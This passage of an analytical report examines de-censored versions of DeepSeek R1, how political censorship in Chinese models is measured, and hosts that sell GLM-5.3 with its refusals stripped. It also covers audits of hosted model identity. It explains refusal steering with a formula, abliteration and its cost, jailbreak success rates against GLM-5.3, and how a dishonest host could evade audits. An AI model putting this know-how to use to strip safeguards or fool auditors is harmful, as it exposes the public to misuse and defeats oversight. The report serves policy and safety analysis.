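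Perplexity states that de-censoring had "no impact" on R1's core reasoning ability, but Microsoft reports a "significant regression" for R1 1776 on a set of maths problems in Chinese. Both can be right if Perplexity's benchmarks were mostly in English. Microsoft's result is more useful to a deployer with Chinese-speaking customers, though Microsoft competes with Perplexity.

### Accuracy and the Chinese-language gap

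Naseh and colleagues, academics with no rival model to sell, sent all 10,030 of their English questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's own service. The model censored none of them. This strongly supports Perplexity's claim to have removed the censorship, at least in English.

The accuracy test went worse for Perplexity. The researchers took 600 of the questions, got the unmodified R1 to answer them in full, and had two OpenAI models judge which was more accurate, R1's answer or the one from Perplexity's version. The o3 model chose the original R1's answer in 62.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 chose it in 58.2%. Chance alone would almost never produce margins that large in 600 comparisons.

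One question concerned Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident. R1 1776, the retrained model, called him a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1's assessment, both claims were wrong, because his activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and he signed the charter but didn't write it. The original R1 got this right. The Tiananmen error is the sort one might expect if retraining had taught the model to connect dissidents with those protests.

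The result calls for caution because the judges were language models, and a preference between two answers doesn't show how many errors either contains. Naseh's team also had some stake in the result, since they were comparing Perplexity's retraining with their own method of getting round the censorship. Still, they tested whether R1 1776's answers were true, whereas Perplexity and Microsoft tested whether it answered.

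Retraining may have changed Chinese-language answers much less than English ones. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) describes a test of the free version of R1 1776. In English, the model handled most contested topics with more nuance than R1. In Chinese, it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China since ancient times. On Xinjiang, it praised the government's record and blamed accusations of human rights abuses on "ideological bias" abroad.

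This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's figure of 99.1%. If Microsoft spread its prompts evenly over eleven languages, about 300 were in Chinese. R1 1776 failed on about 30 prompts, so even if every failure was in Chinese, it would have answered about nine out of ten Chinese prompts. The China Media Project, a research group, describes only a few questions, and the free service may have differed from the published weights. Microsoft's test may also have accepted answers that a specialist in Chinese propaganda would recognise as the official line. Anyone planning to offer the model in Chinese would need to run a separate test.

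The same researchers found that some hosts hadn't tried to retrain R1. Nvidia offered the model to businesses through its own software, and a trial version repeated Chinese state language on Taiwan and Xinjiang. In its product information, Nvidia described trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" and left it to developers using the service to adapt the model. Nvidia had far more money and expertise for this than most of its customers, who might not notice the problem until one of their users asked about Taiwan.

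### Slanted answers that pass a refusal test

Chinese propaganda often works by what officials call "guidance", which includes stressing certain facts and crowding out unfavourable ones. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) therefore advised testers to look beyond the well-known forbidden subjects. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) supports this advice. It tested nine open-weight models and found that slanted answers were far more common than refusals. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answered all 16 questions on subjects sensitive to the CCP, although two of the answers were short censorship scripts. The newer Qwen models rarely refused, but their answers scored at the top of the scale for slant. A company that tried to de-censor such a model by removing its refusals would change very little.

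Other researchers still find many refusals. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises a 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, and the Western models 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less reliable, disputing the premise, leaving out important information or inventing facts. Results depend on which models and questions researchers choose, but in both studies a count of refusals understates the problem.

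*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) classifies 23.0% of Chinese-language political answers as deflections, which avoid a question without refusing it, compared with 2.2% of English ones. It also found that refusals of otherwise identical political activity depended on whether the activity concerned China, and that they rose with its potential for collective action. A test that includes only criticisms of Chinese leaders might therefore miss some of the most heavily restricted subjects.

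The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models' answers with CCP talking points. A model's score is the average percentage of talking points that its answers align with. An answer that agreed with one of a question's four talking points would score 25%. CAISI runs the weights on its own machines, so the scores don't reflect any filters on a developer's service.

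In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one of them, V3.1, aligned with these narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

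That December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528, an updated version of R1, scored about the same in Chinese and was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then, so these scores aren't comparable with the September ones.

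None of these evaluations included R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1, and two that CAISI published in 2026 leave out political censorship. One tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost. The other, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers capability, security and safeguards against misuse.

### Later de-censored models

Companies have continued to sell de-censored models, and researchers have looked for cheaper ways to make them. Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) announced a version of R1 with 300 billion fewer weights and without the political censorship, and called it "unbiased". The company tested it on only around 25 questions, with GPT-5 as the judge. Even if a model passed all 25, its true censorship rate on similar questions could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

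In July 2026, Multiverse Computing (2026) released altered versions of two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, for uses such as journalism and policy research. The company removed the political restrictions from the weights because, it argues, a user could bypass a system prompt or filter, or the restrictions could resurface unpredictably. It measured the results with an internal benchmark. It also sells both models through its own service, so it hosts models that it has altered.

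*Refusal steering* needs no retraining. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers compare these numbers for questions that the model refuses and questions that it answers, and from the difference they calculate a direction, *v*. While the model runs, the software replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength and sign of the push away from refusal. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that this reduced political refusals from 81% to 35% in one Qwen model with four billion weights, and from 89% to 33% in another. Both models still refused about a third of the questions, and these figures don't show whether the new answers were slanted.

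Censorship may also disappear as a side effect of *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Naseh's team tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and none censored more than 0.3% of the questions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

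Political slant can survive retraining. The American company Bespoke Labs trained Bespoke-Stratos-32B using R1. When the China Media Project asked the model about Taiwan, it recommended keeping an open mind, then immediately added that Taiwan was an integral part of Chinese territory.

Retraining can also add censorship. Naseh and colleagues retrained a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. It then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other Chinese topics. Its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores wouldn't have noticed the censorship. A deployer who fine-tunes a de-censored model on carelessly collected data could bring some of the censorship back.

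R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 are now largely unavailable as hosted models on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* (2025) lists MAI-DS-R1 as unavailable, with no provider since 12 December 2025. OpenRouter's *Perplexity* (2025) still had an entry for R1 1776 in November 2026, but with no price or provider. The same list includes a price for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro and describes it as "powered by DeepSeek R1". The description doesn't mention R1 1776, so a customer can't tell from it whether the model uses the de-censored weights. Microsoft and Perplexity both published their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can still run a copy.

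### Is a de-censored model unbiased?

The claim to be unbiased depends on who chose the topics and who decided what the right answers were. Perplexity's experts chose subjects because the CCP censors them. That makes sense for removing the CCP's censorship, but it concentrates the training data on matters that embarrass one government. A model could learn to criticise that government more readily than others even if every answer in the data was true. Outsiders can't check the answers against Perplexity's sources because the company didn't disclose them. Microsoft disclosed that language models, including R1, wrote the answers in its data, which does little to ensure that they are neutral.

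Some critics argue that Perplexity replaced one bias with another. The blog post *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025) accuses the company of rebranding the bias and cites the model's patriotic name as a sign of a Western agenda. In *Report*, posted on the model's Hugging Face page, the user c0rnP1ex called the model anti-China propaganda and urged the AI community to reject it. It is fair to criticize the name, but the name isn't evidence that any particular answer is wrong.

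The answers on population control are better evidence for a mild form of the objection. The question didn't mention any country, but both retrained models used China's one-child policy as an example of coercion, and R1 1776 introduced it as a case of misuse by "authoritarian regimes". Neither mentioned India, whose government sterilised millions of people in the 1970s, many of them under pressure. The criticism of the one-child policy is reasonable, but someone who read only these answers might conclude that coercive population control was particular to China.

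Supporters of de-censoring can reply that many of the disputed questions have factual answers. Chinese troops killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, and a model that states this isn't replacing the Chinese government's opinion with the American government's. They are right about this, but by the same reasoning, retrained models should also be judged on factual accuracy. The kind of checking that exposes R1's evasions also exposed R1 1776's false account of Qin Yongmin.

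Fact-checking can confirm that the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, but it can't settle whether Taiwan ought to belong to it. That is a political dispute, and a neutral answer would explain who holds which position. Emphasis is even harder to judge, because an answer can mislead through its choice of true statements. One test is to ask the same question about several countries, for example about police violence against protesters in China, France and the United States. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* used Western parallels of this kind, and the models' answers to them scored about 1.0 for slant. The same method could show whether R1 1776 is harsher on China than on other governments with similar records.

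Testers also need a baseline for comparison, and Western models are an imperfect one. Naseh's team treated o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China and found that the original R1's full answers were closer to its answers than R1 1776's were in 70% of cases. But Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Some of the slant in Chinese-language answers may therefore come from Chinese training text, without any developer adding it on purpose.

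Government tests raise the same problem of who decides. According to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025), the State and Commerce Departments used a standard set of questions to measure how closely Chinese models followed Beijing's talking points. When CAISI published its results on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited them as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His department's interest in the outcome is a good reason for it to publish the questions and marking scheme, but not a reason to dismiss the scores.

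Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, are pessimistic about retraining. They tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the qualitative study. They also cite companies in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that adapted Chinese models to censor material on human rights or promote narrower definitions of those rights. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to follow their own government's line as easily as to remove Beijing's. The licences of many Chinese models don't require a company to name the model underneath its product, so users may not know whose choices shaped the answers they get.

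Microsoft warns in the model card for MAI-DS-R1 that the model may produce politically sensitive content that conflicts with local law, and it makes operators responsible for complying with the law. Microsoft chose what the model would learn about Chinese politics, but a host in a country that restricts such speech would have to deal with the authorities.

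## Why do some hosts sell models that no longer refuse?

Perplexity and Microsoft retrained R1 to answer political questions. Some hosts go much further and sell models that have undergone *refusal removal* and seldom decline even harmful requests. These hosts advertise to security researchers and content moderators, whose work involves material that ordinary models refuse to process. Criminals can use the same service, including those who couldn't run such a large model themselves.

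### What abliteration.ai sells

The start-up abliteration.ai sells access to an altered copy of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced on 14 August 2026. According to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), abliteration.ai removed the refusals itself and doesn't offer the altered weights for download. Customers therefore can't inspect what the company changed.

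Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers as red teams (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses), trust-and-safety staff, machine-learning researchers, makers of training data, and defence and government contractors. Some of them have an obvious need for a model that doesn't refuse. For example, a company training a filter to recognise threats needs thousands of sample threats, which a model that refuses to write threats can't supply.

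An app that already uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface can easily switch to the host by changing the web address and key. The host sells the altered GLM-5.3 as "Abliterated Large v2". It discloses on its home page which model this is, but the name includes neither "Z.ai" nor "GLM", so people who use an app built on it may not learn where the model came from or that someone removed its refusals.

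The company also sells a "Policy Gateway", which lets the customer write rules to replace the model's refusals. The gateway can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request, and it sends the reason to the customer's logging system. In the examples on the home page, it refuses to help someone harass a co-worker because a rule forbids harassment. It allows a request for a demonstration attack on a known software flaw because the request "matched authorized offsec policy" (offsec means offensive security). But nobody can tell from the text of a request whether the target's owner agreed to the attack. If the customer wrote the policy, the only evidence that the attack is authorized is the customer's word.

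The company's slogan is "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." This is fair for a customer that wants to control its own staff. A security firm could write rules that fit its work better than Z.ai's refusals did, and it would have a log of every decision. But a customer who is an attacker also gets to write the rules, whereas refusals in the model's weights at least apply to every customer.

The service also keeps no requests or answers by default. Security firms have good reason to want this because their requests may describe holes in a client's network. But without these records, the host has little to examine if the police ask about a customer, and it can't easily notice someone who spreads an attack over many harmless-looking requests. Renascence's *Open-weight AI models now sold with safety filters stripped* (2026) summarises reporting by The Decoder that people could easily misuse the service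 to get instructions for malware.

### Which of Z.ai's safeguards reach another host?

Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 could be dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and that the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Only selected security partners would have access during that time. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that the company initially limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to partners and verified users.

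Z.ai also said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train the model to reject malicious tasks. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed no Chinese lab had previously publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

| Z.ai's safeguard | What another host gets |
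|---|---|
| Training to reject malicious tasks | Included in the weights, until someone removes it |
| Screening of risky requests | Nothing, unless the host builds its own |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Nothing, unless the host builds its own |
| Access limited to partners and verified users | Nothing, since the host chooses its own customers |
| Two-week delay | Any improvements to the weights made in that time |

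The downloaded model does seem to retain its refusal training. In *More refusals than 5.2* on Hugging Face, a user praised GLM-5.3 but complained that it refused more than its predecessor, with the same wording as Claude. This is one person's impression, but it fits Anthropic's finding that the unaltered model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Once Z.ai had published the weights, any further limits depended on the host, and any host could sell the model without asking who was buying. Doubleword, an ordinary host, lists GLM-5.3 for uses that include cybersecurity analysis, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.

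### How capable is GLM-5.3?

Much of the argument depends on what GLM-5.3 can do, because removing refusals from a weak model would matter little. In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview five months earlier, only to selected defenders, because it was so good at building *exploits*, which are working attacks on particular software flaws. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the two organisations' results.

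| Test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview, 6% | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best American score, 100% | CAISI |
| ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best American score, 44.4% | CAISI |

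GLM-5.3 looks almost equal to its rival in Anthropic's figures but far behind in CAISI's. Vonk attributes the difference to scoring methods, but the choice of rival probably matters too. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a five-month-old model, while CAISI compared it with the best American score. Both reports are consistent with a model that matches the April frontier and trails the September frontier by four months. The gaps in Anthropic's tests are also small enough to be due to chance.

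An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a working attack from them, and Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw into a working attack, in a run that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

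Both organisations tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. The scores therefore compare what the models can do and don't show much about what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards separately. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, partly because, as Vonk points out, some of them require control over the model that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. The result is good evidence that open weights are harder to protect, but weaker evidence that Z.ai trained its model badly.

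Anthropic says that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk notes that Anthropic's report doesn't mention the two-week delay. Z.ai may well have done serious safety work in those two weeks, but anyone with the weights could undo whatever it added to the model.

### Where the $4,400 figure comes from

A report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the cost of removing a model's safeguards a political issue. After a seven-month investigation of Chinese models in American business, the committees reported that one model's refusal rate was cut from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. According to the foreword, people can strip away the model's safeguards "for a few thousand dollars in compute".

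The $4,400 figure comes from Anthropic, which removed GLM-5.3's refusals as an experiment. According to Vonk, the altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The committees' percentages fall within Anthropic's range, so they may describe part of the same results. The two reports should count as one piece of evidence.

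In a footnote, Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about $1,200. Both figures cover the removal but not the machines needed to run the model afterwards.

The altered model attempted at least 88% of the harmful requests, but some of its answers may have been wrong. Its steady science scores suggest that it lost little knowledge, although answering science questions is a different task from building an exploit.

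Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It keeps its own models' weights private, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk writes that the concern can be "genuine" and "convenient at the same time". OpenAI also competes with Z.ai, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with strong cyber skills.

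Other evidence supports Anthropic's main claims. CAISI reached a similar view of the model's abilities. Altered copies appeared online within days of the release, and abliteration.ai was selling its own altered copy by 7 September, about ten days after the weights came out. The start-up profits from removing refusals, so it has no reason to help Anthropic make its case, and its product shows that a small company can do the work quickly. The exact cost and refusal rates come only from Anthropic's experiment.

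### What Hugging Face needed in July 2026

The best-known argument for models that refuse less comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when commercial models declined to help with the investigation. To work quickly, the staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack data, including the attacker's commands. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) explains that the commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an exploit from an attacker asking for one.

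Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, which has about 753 billion weights. It could run the model on machines it controlled, so none of the data had to leave the company. The model was about a month old. CAISI had rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It had also described the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

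This is a strong argument for publishing weights. A safeguard does real damage when it stops the victim of an attack from reading its own logs, and Hugging Face couldn't wait for an American company to approve an exception.

This argument is weaker for hosts like abliteration.ai, because Hugging Face used the model as Z.ai had published it, not a version sold with its refusals removed. Hugging Face also benefited from keeping the data in-house, whereas a third-party host would have received records of the break-in.

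But few companies could have done the same. A hospital that discovers a break-in on a Sunday night is unlikely to have the hardware for a 753-billion-parameter model, or anyone on duty who could set it up. A hosted model that doesn't refuse to read the attack code could help the hospital a great deal.

Programs for vetted users are another solution. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Such programs work well for planned searches, but an organisation that had never applied would still lack access during an attack unless the developer could approve it within hours.

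### Does hosting add to the danger?

Supporters of open models argue that trying to keep these models from criminals is pointless. An article in Lawfare calls it "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommends that they put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private systems. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues more broadly in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) that open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

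A host can defend selling an altered copy of GLM-5.3 by arguing that anyone can download the model and remove its refusals, so the sale seems to add no risk.

Most people who can download GLM-5.3 can't run it, because its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware. A host removes that obstacle and spares customers the skill and most of the cost of altering the weights. If it spends $4,400 on the alteration and has a thousand customers, the cost is $4.40 per customer.

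Hosting these models helps some criminals more than others. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that AI agents running in private could help with many stages of an attack, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. An organised gang that wants privacy has good reason to rent machines and run its own copy, so closing abliteration.ai would barely slow it down. Closing the site would do more to stop amateurs acting alone, who are less capable but much more numerous.

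The House committees cite attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are a serious warning about open-weight models, but a much less direct one about hosts that remove refusals.

Hosting an altered model has one safety advantage over publishing its weights: a host can be identified and held accountable, and it can check who its customers are, keep records and cut someone off. Vonk describes whoever strips a model's refusals and posts the result online as "a third party answerable to no one", and nobody can recall the copies. A service that sold only to verified security firms and hospitals, and kept logs for investigating abuse, could meet most of the needs that abliteration.ai advertises with much less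 risk.

abliteration.ai keeps its altered weights private, so it could still run its service that way. Instead, it invites visitors to its home page to sign up and try the model for free, with no requests kept by default.

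## Is the hosted copy the same model as the published weights?

abliteration.ai tells customers that it has altered GLM-5.3. Most hosts sell an open-weight model under its developer's name, so customers assume that they are getting the published weights, run as the developer intended. Often they aren't. When researchers audited hosted copies of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, about a third of the endpoints gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. A difference can come from a mistake, a cost saving or a deliberate swap, and the tests that detect it rarely reveal which.

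### How the same weights give different results

In August 2025, within a week of OpenAI releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination 32 times on each host that sold the model. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the scores. Six hosts, including Together AI and Fireworks, scored 93.3%. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80%, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, 36.7%.

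Azure had the right weights. The model has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. The testers had set it to "high", but Azure's old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, ignored the setting and ran every request at "medium". Microsoft updated the software, and by 20 August Azure also scored 93.3%. Amazon's score had fallen to 80%, and Willison found no explanation.

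Some hosts still ignore reasoning settings. In September 2026, Moustafa sent one prompt to most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, three times each at low, high and maximum effort, and counted the reasoning tokens. Most hosts followed the setting, but the exceptions were DigitalOcean, GMICloud, Mancer and Venice. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) switched reasoning off in every request, but 14 combinations of model and host reasoned anyway.

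New models are hard to serve correctly because they often use a new chat template or tool-call format, which the serving software has to support. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI had changes to two popular serving programs ready on the day it released Kimi K2, but getting the model to run properly still took weeks of further work. Hosts therefore differ most in a model's first weeks, when many people are trying it.

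In a test of 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls, all with the required structure. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that when an engineer tried to match this with the same model on vLLM, the first results were "shockingly different".

A model writes a tool call as marked-up text. The host's software, called a parser, has to recognise that text and convert it into a structured request the deployer's app can run. If the parser misses the call, the customer sees a line of markup and nothing happens. Moustafa also received responses in which the model had put all its output into hidden reasoning. One used 345 tokens and returned a success code with no answer. Oliva blames bad tool calls on parsers more often than on quantization. OpenRouter, which published the article, has checked billions of tool calls.

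Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, can ruin the model. It slightly changes the score of every candidate token, and when two tokens nearly tie, that can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. The damage is usually small with eight bits per weight, but it can be total with two or three. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) reports such failures in the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Of 305 downloadable files tested on programming tasks, seven solved at most six of 164. Those seven still produced text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing.

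All seven were low-bit versions of models with no more than four billion weights. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the files weren't corrupted. Whoever made them had skipped calibration, in which software runs sample text through the model to find out which weights need the most careful rounding. With calibration, one of the models solved between 76 and 113 tasks at three compression levels where it had previously solved none. The uncalibrated method worked well enough on a smaller model from the same family, so a host can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

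A host can also serve a different model on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a host that charges for a model with 405 billion weights but runs one with 70 billion keeps the difference in cost. A host might also divert requests to another version only when its machines are busy. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) says OpenRouter doesn't believe any of its hosts has ever intentionally compromised quality. OpenRouter sees more of their traffic than almost anyone, but it is also their business partner.

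### How Model Equality Testing works

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks a hosted model's identity by comparing its answers with those from a trusted copy of the published weights. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, many times each, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Single answers aren't enough, because a model that picks tokens at random can give different answers to the same prompt. Asking the model its name is a poor check, since the host can put any name in the system prompt.

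The test needs a number for how far apart two collections are. It uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which in its squared form is

MMD² = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

where *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the trusted copy, *z* and *z*′ are two answers from the host, E is the average over many such pairs, and *k*, called the kernel, is a score for how similar two answers are. The first two terms measure how much each model's answers resemble one another. The last measures how much they resemble the other model's answers. If both models are the same, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

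The simplest kernel scores 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 if they don't. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Host | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Two answers from the published weights match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Two from the host match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and an answer from each match with probability 0.35 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.43. The squared discrepancy is 0.54 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.06. With this kernel, the squared discrepancy always equals the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities, here 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01.

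Exact matching fails on long answers. If a model writes 50 tokens about a bank, ten attempts may give ten different texts, and the auditor finds no matches within either collection or between them. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two answers have the same token. "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank opened in 1975" do not match exactly, but they agree at most positions. This kernel can in principle miss a difference that exact matching would eventually find, but it needs far fewer answers to detect the usual differences.

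Two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance. In the example above, ten answers from each source might split 7, 2, 1 and 5, 3, 2, which isn't enough evidence to accuse a host. To measure how large a gap chance can produce, the auditor uses a *permutation test*: they pool the two sets of answers, randomly split them into two new groups and recalculate the discrepancy. If only 20 of 1,000 such shuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The auditor sets the cutoff for an accusation in advance, which determines how often an honest host would be accused.

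Gao and colleagues first tried the test on copies they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and collected ten answers per prompt. The test was set to wrongly flag an unaltered copy 5% of the time. Its median *power*, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own output. The test was much worse at detecting 16-bit copies, which are closest to the originals.

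The test also detected retraining. After only 42 training steps on programming data, a Llama model's continuations of Wikipedia text had changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time. This supports the earlier worry that retraining on one subject can change how a model behaves on others, though the test can't show whether the model now refuses less.

### Nine hosts and four Llama models

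When Gao and colleagues audited real hosts, they required stronger evidence before flagging an endpoint. They lowered the cutoff to 1%, repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats failed. The endpoint also had to differ from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy, since many hosts reasonably use 16 bits. They tested all four models with the Wikipedia prompts, and the two smaller ones with programming and chat prompts as well. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

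| Host | Endpoints tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| DeepInfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

Perplexity failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of its copy of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's outputs also varied less than those of Meta's weights. All three of its published continuations of a passage about a book of interviews named St. Martin's Press as the publisher and 1988 as the year, while Meta's weights gave two different publishers and years in three attempts. A lower temperature than the researchers requested would have this effect, but the test can't identify the cause.

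Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that might affect answers. Together AI had disclosed quantization and passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication. The conflict of interest isn't a strong reason to doubt the table, because Azure and DeepInfra also passed every test and the researchers released their code and data.

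A flagged endpoint differs from the original but isn't necessarily worse. On the programming prompts, where software can check the answers, larger discrepancies were only moderately correlated with larger gaps in accuracy (R² = 0.392). The results are more than two years old, and hosts have since changed their models and software.

### Later tests and how a host could evade them

Gao's team assumed that a host would not try to hide its changes to a model. Cai and colleagues examined how well tests for such changes work when the host does try to hide them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to be harder for a host to recognise. Bruckner's method, from July 2026, needs only one-word answers from the model.

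| Test | Access it needs | What it can detect | How a dishonest host could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Several text answers per prompt from the host and from a trusted copy | Other models, retraining, many quantized copies | Divert only some requests, or recognise the repeated prompts |
| Rank-based test | One text answer per prompt from the host, and the weights on the auditor's machine | Other models, retraining, hidden jailbreak prompts, many 4-bit copies | Send the prompts likely to expose it to the real model |
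| Comparison of token probabilities | Token probabilities from the host, and the weights on the auditor's machine | Other models, and in principle small changes such as quantization | Withhold the probabilities, or return real ones only to suspected auditors |
| Single-token fingerprints | One-word text answers from the host and from a trusted endpoint | Other models, and hosts whose copies differ greatly | Recognise the questions, or imitate the real model's favourite answers |

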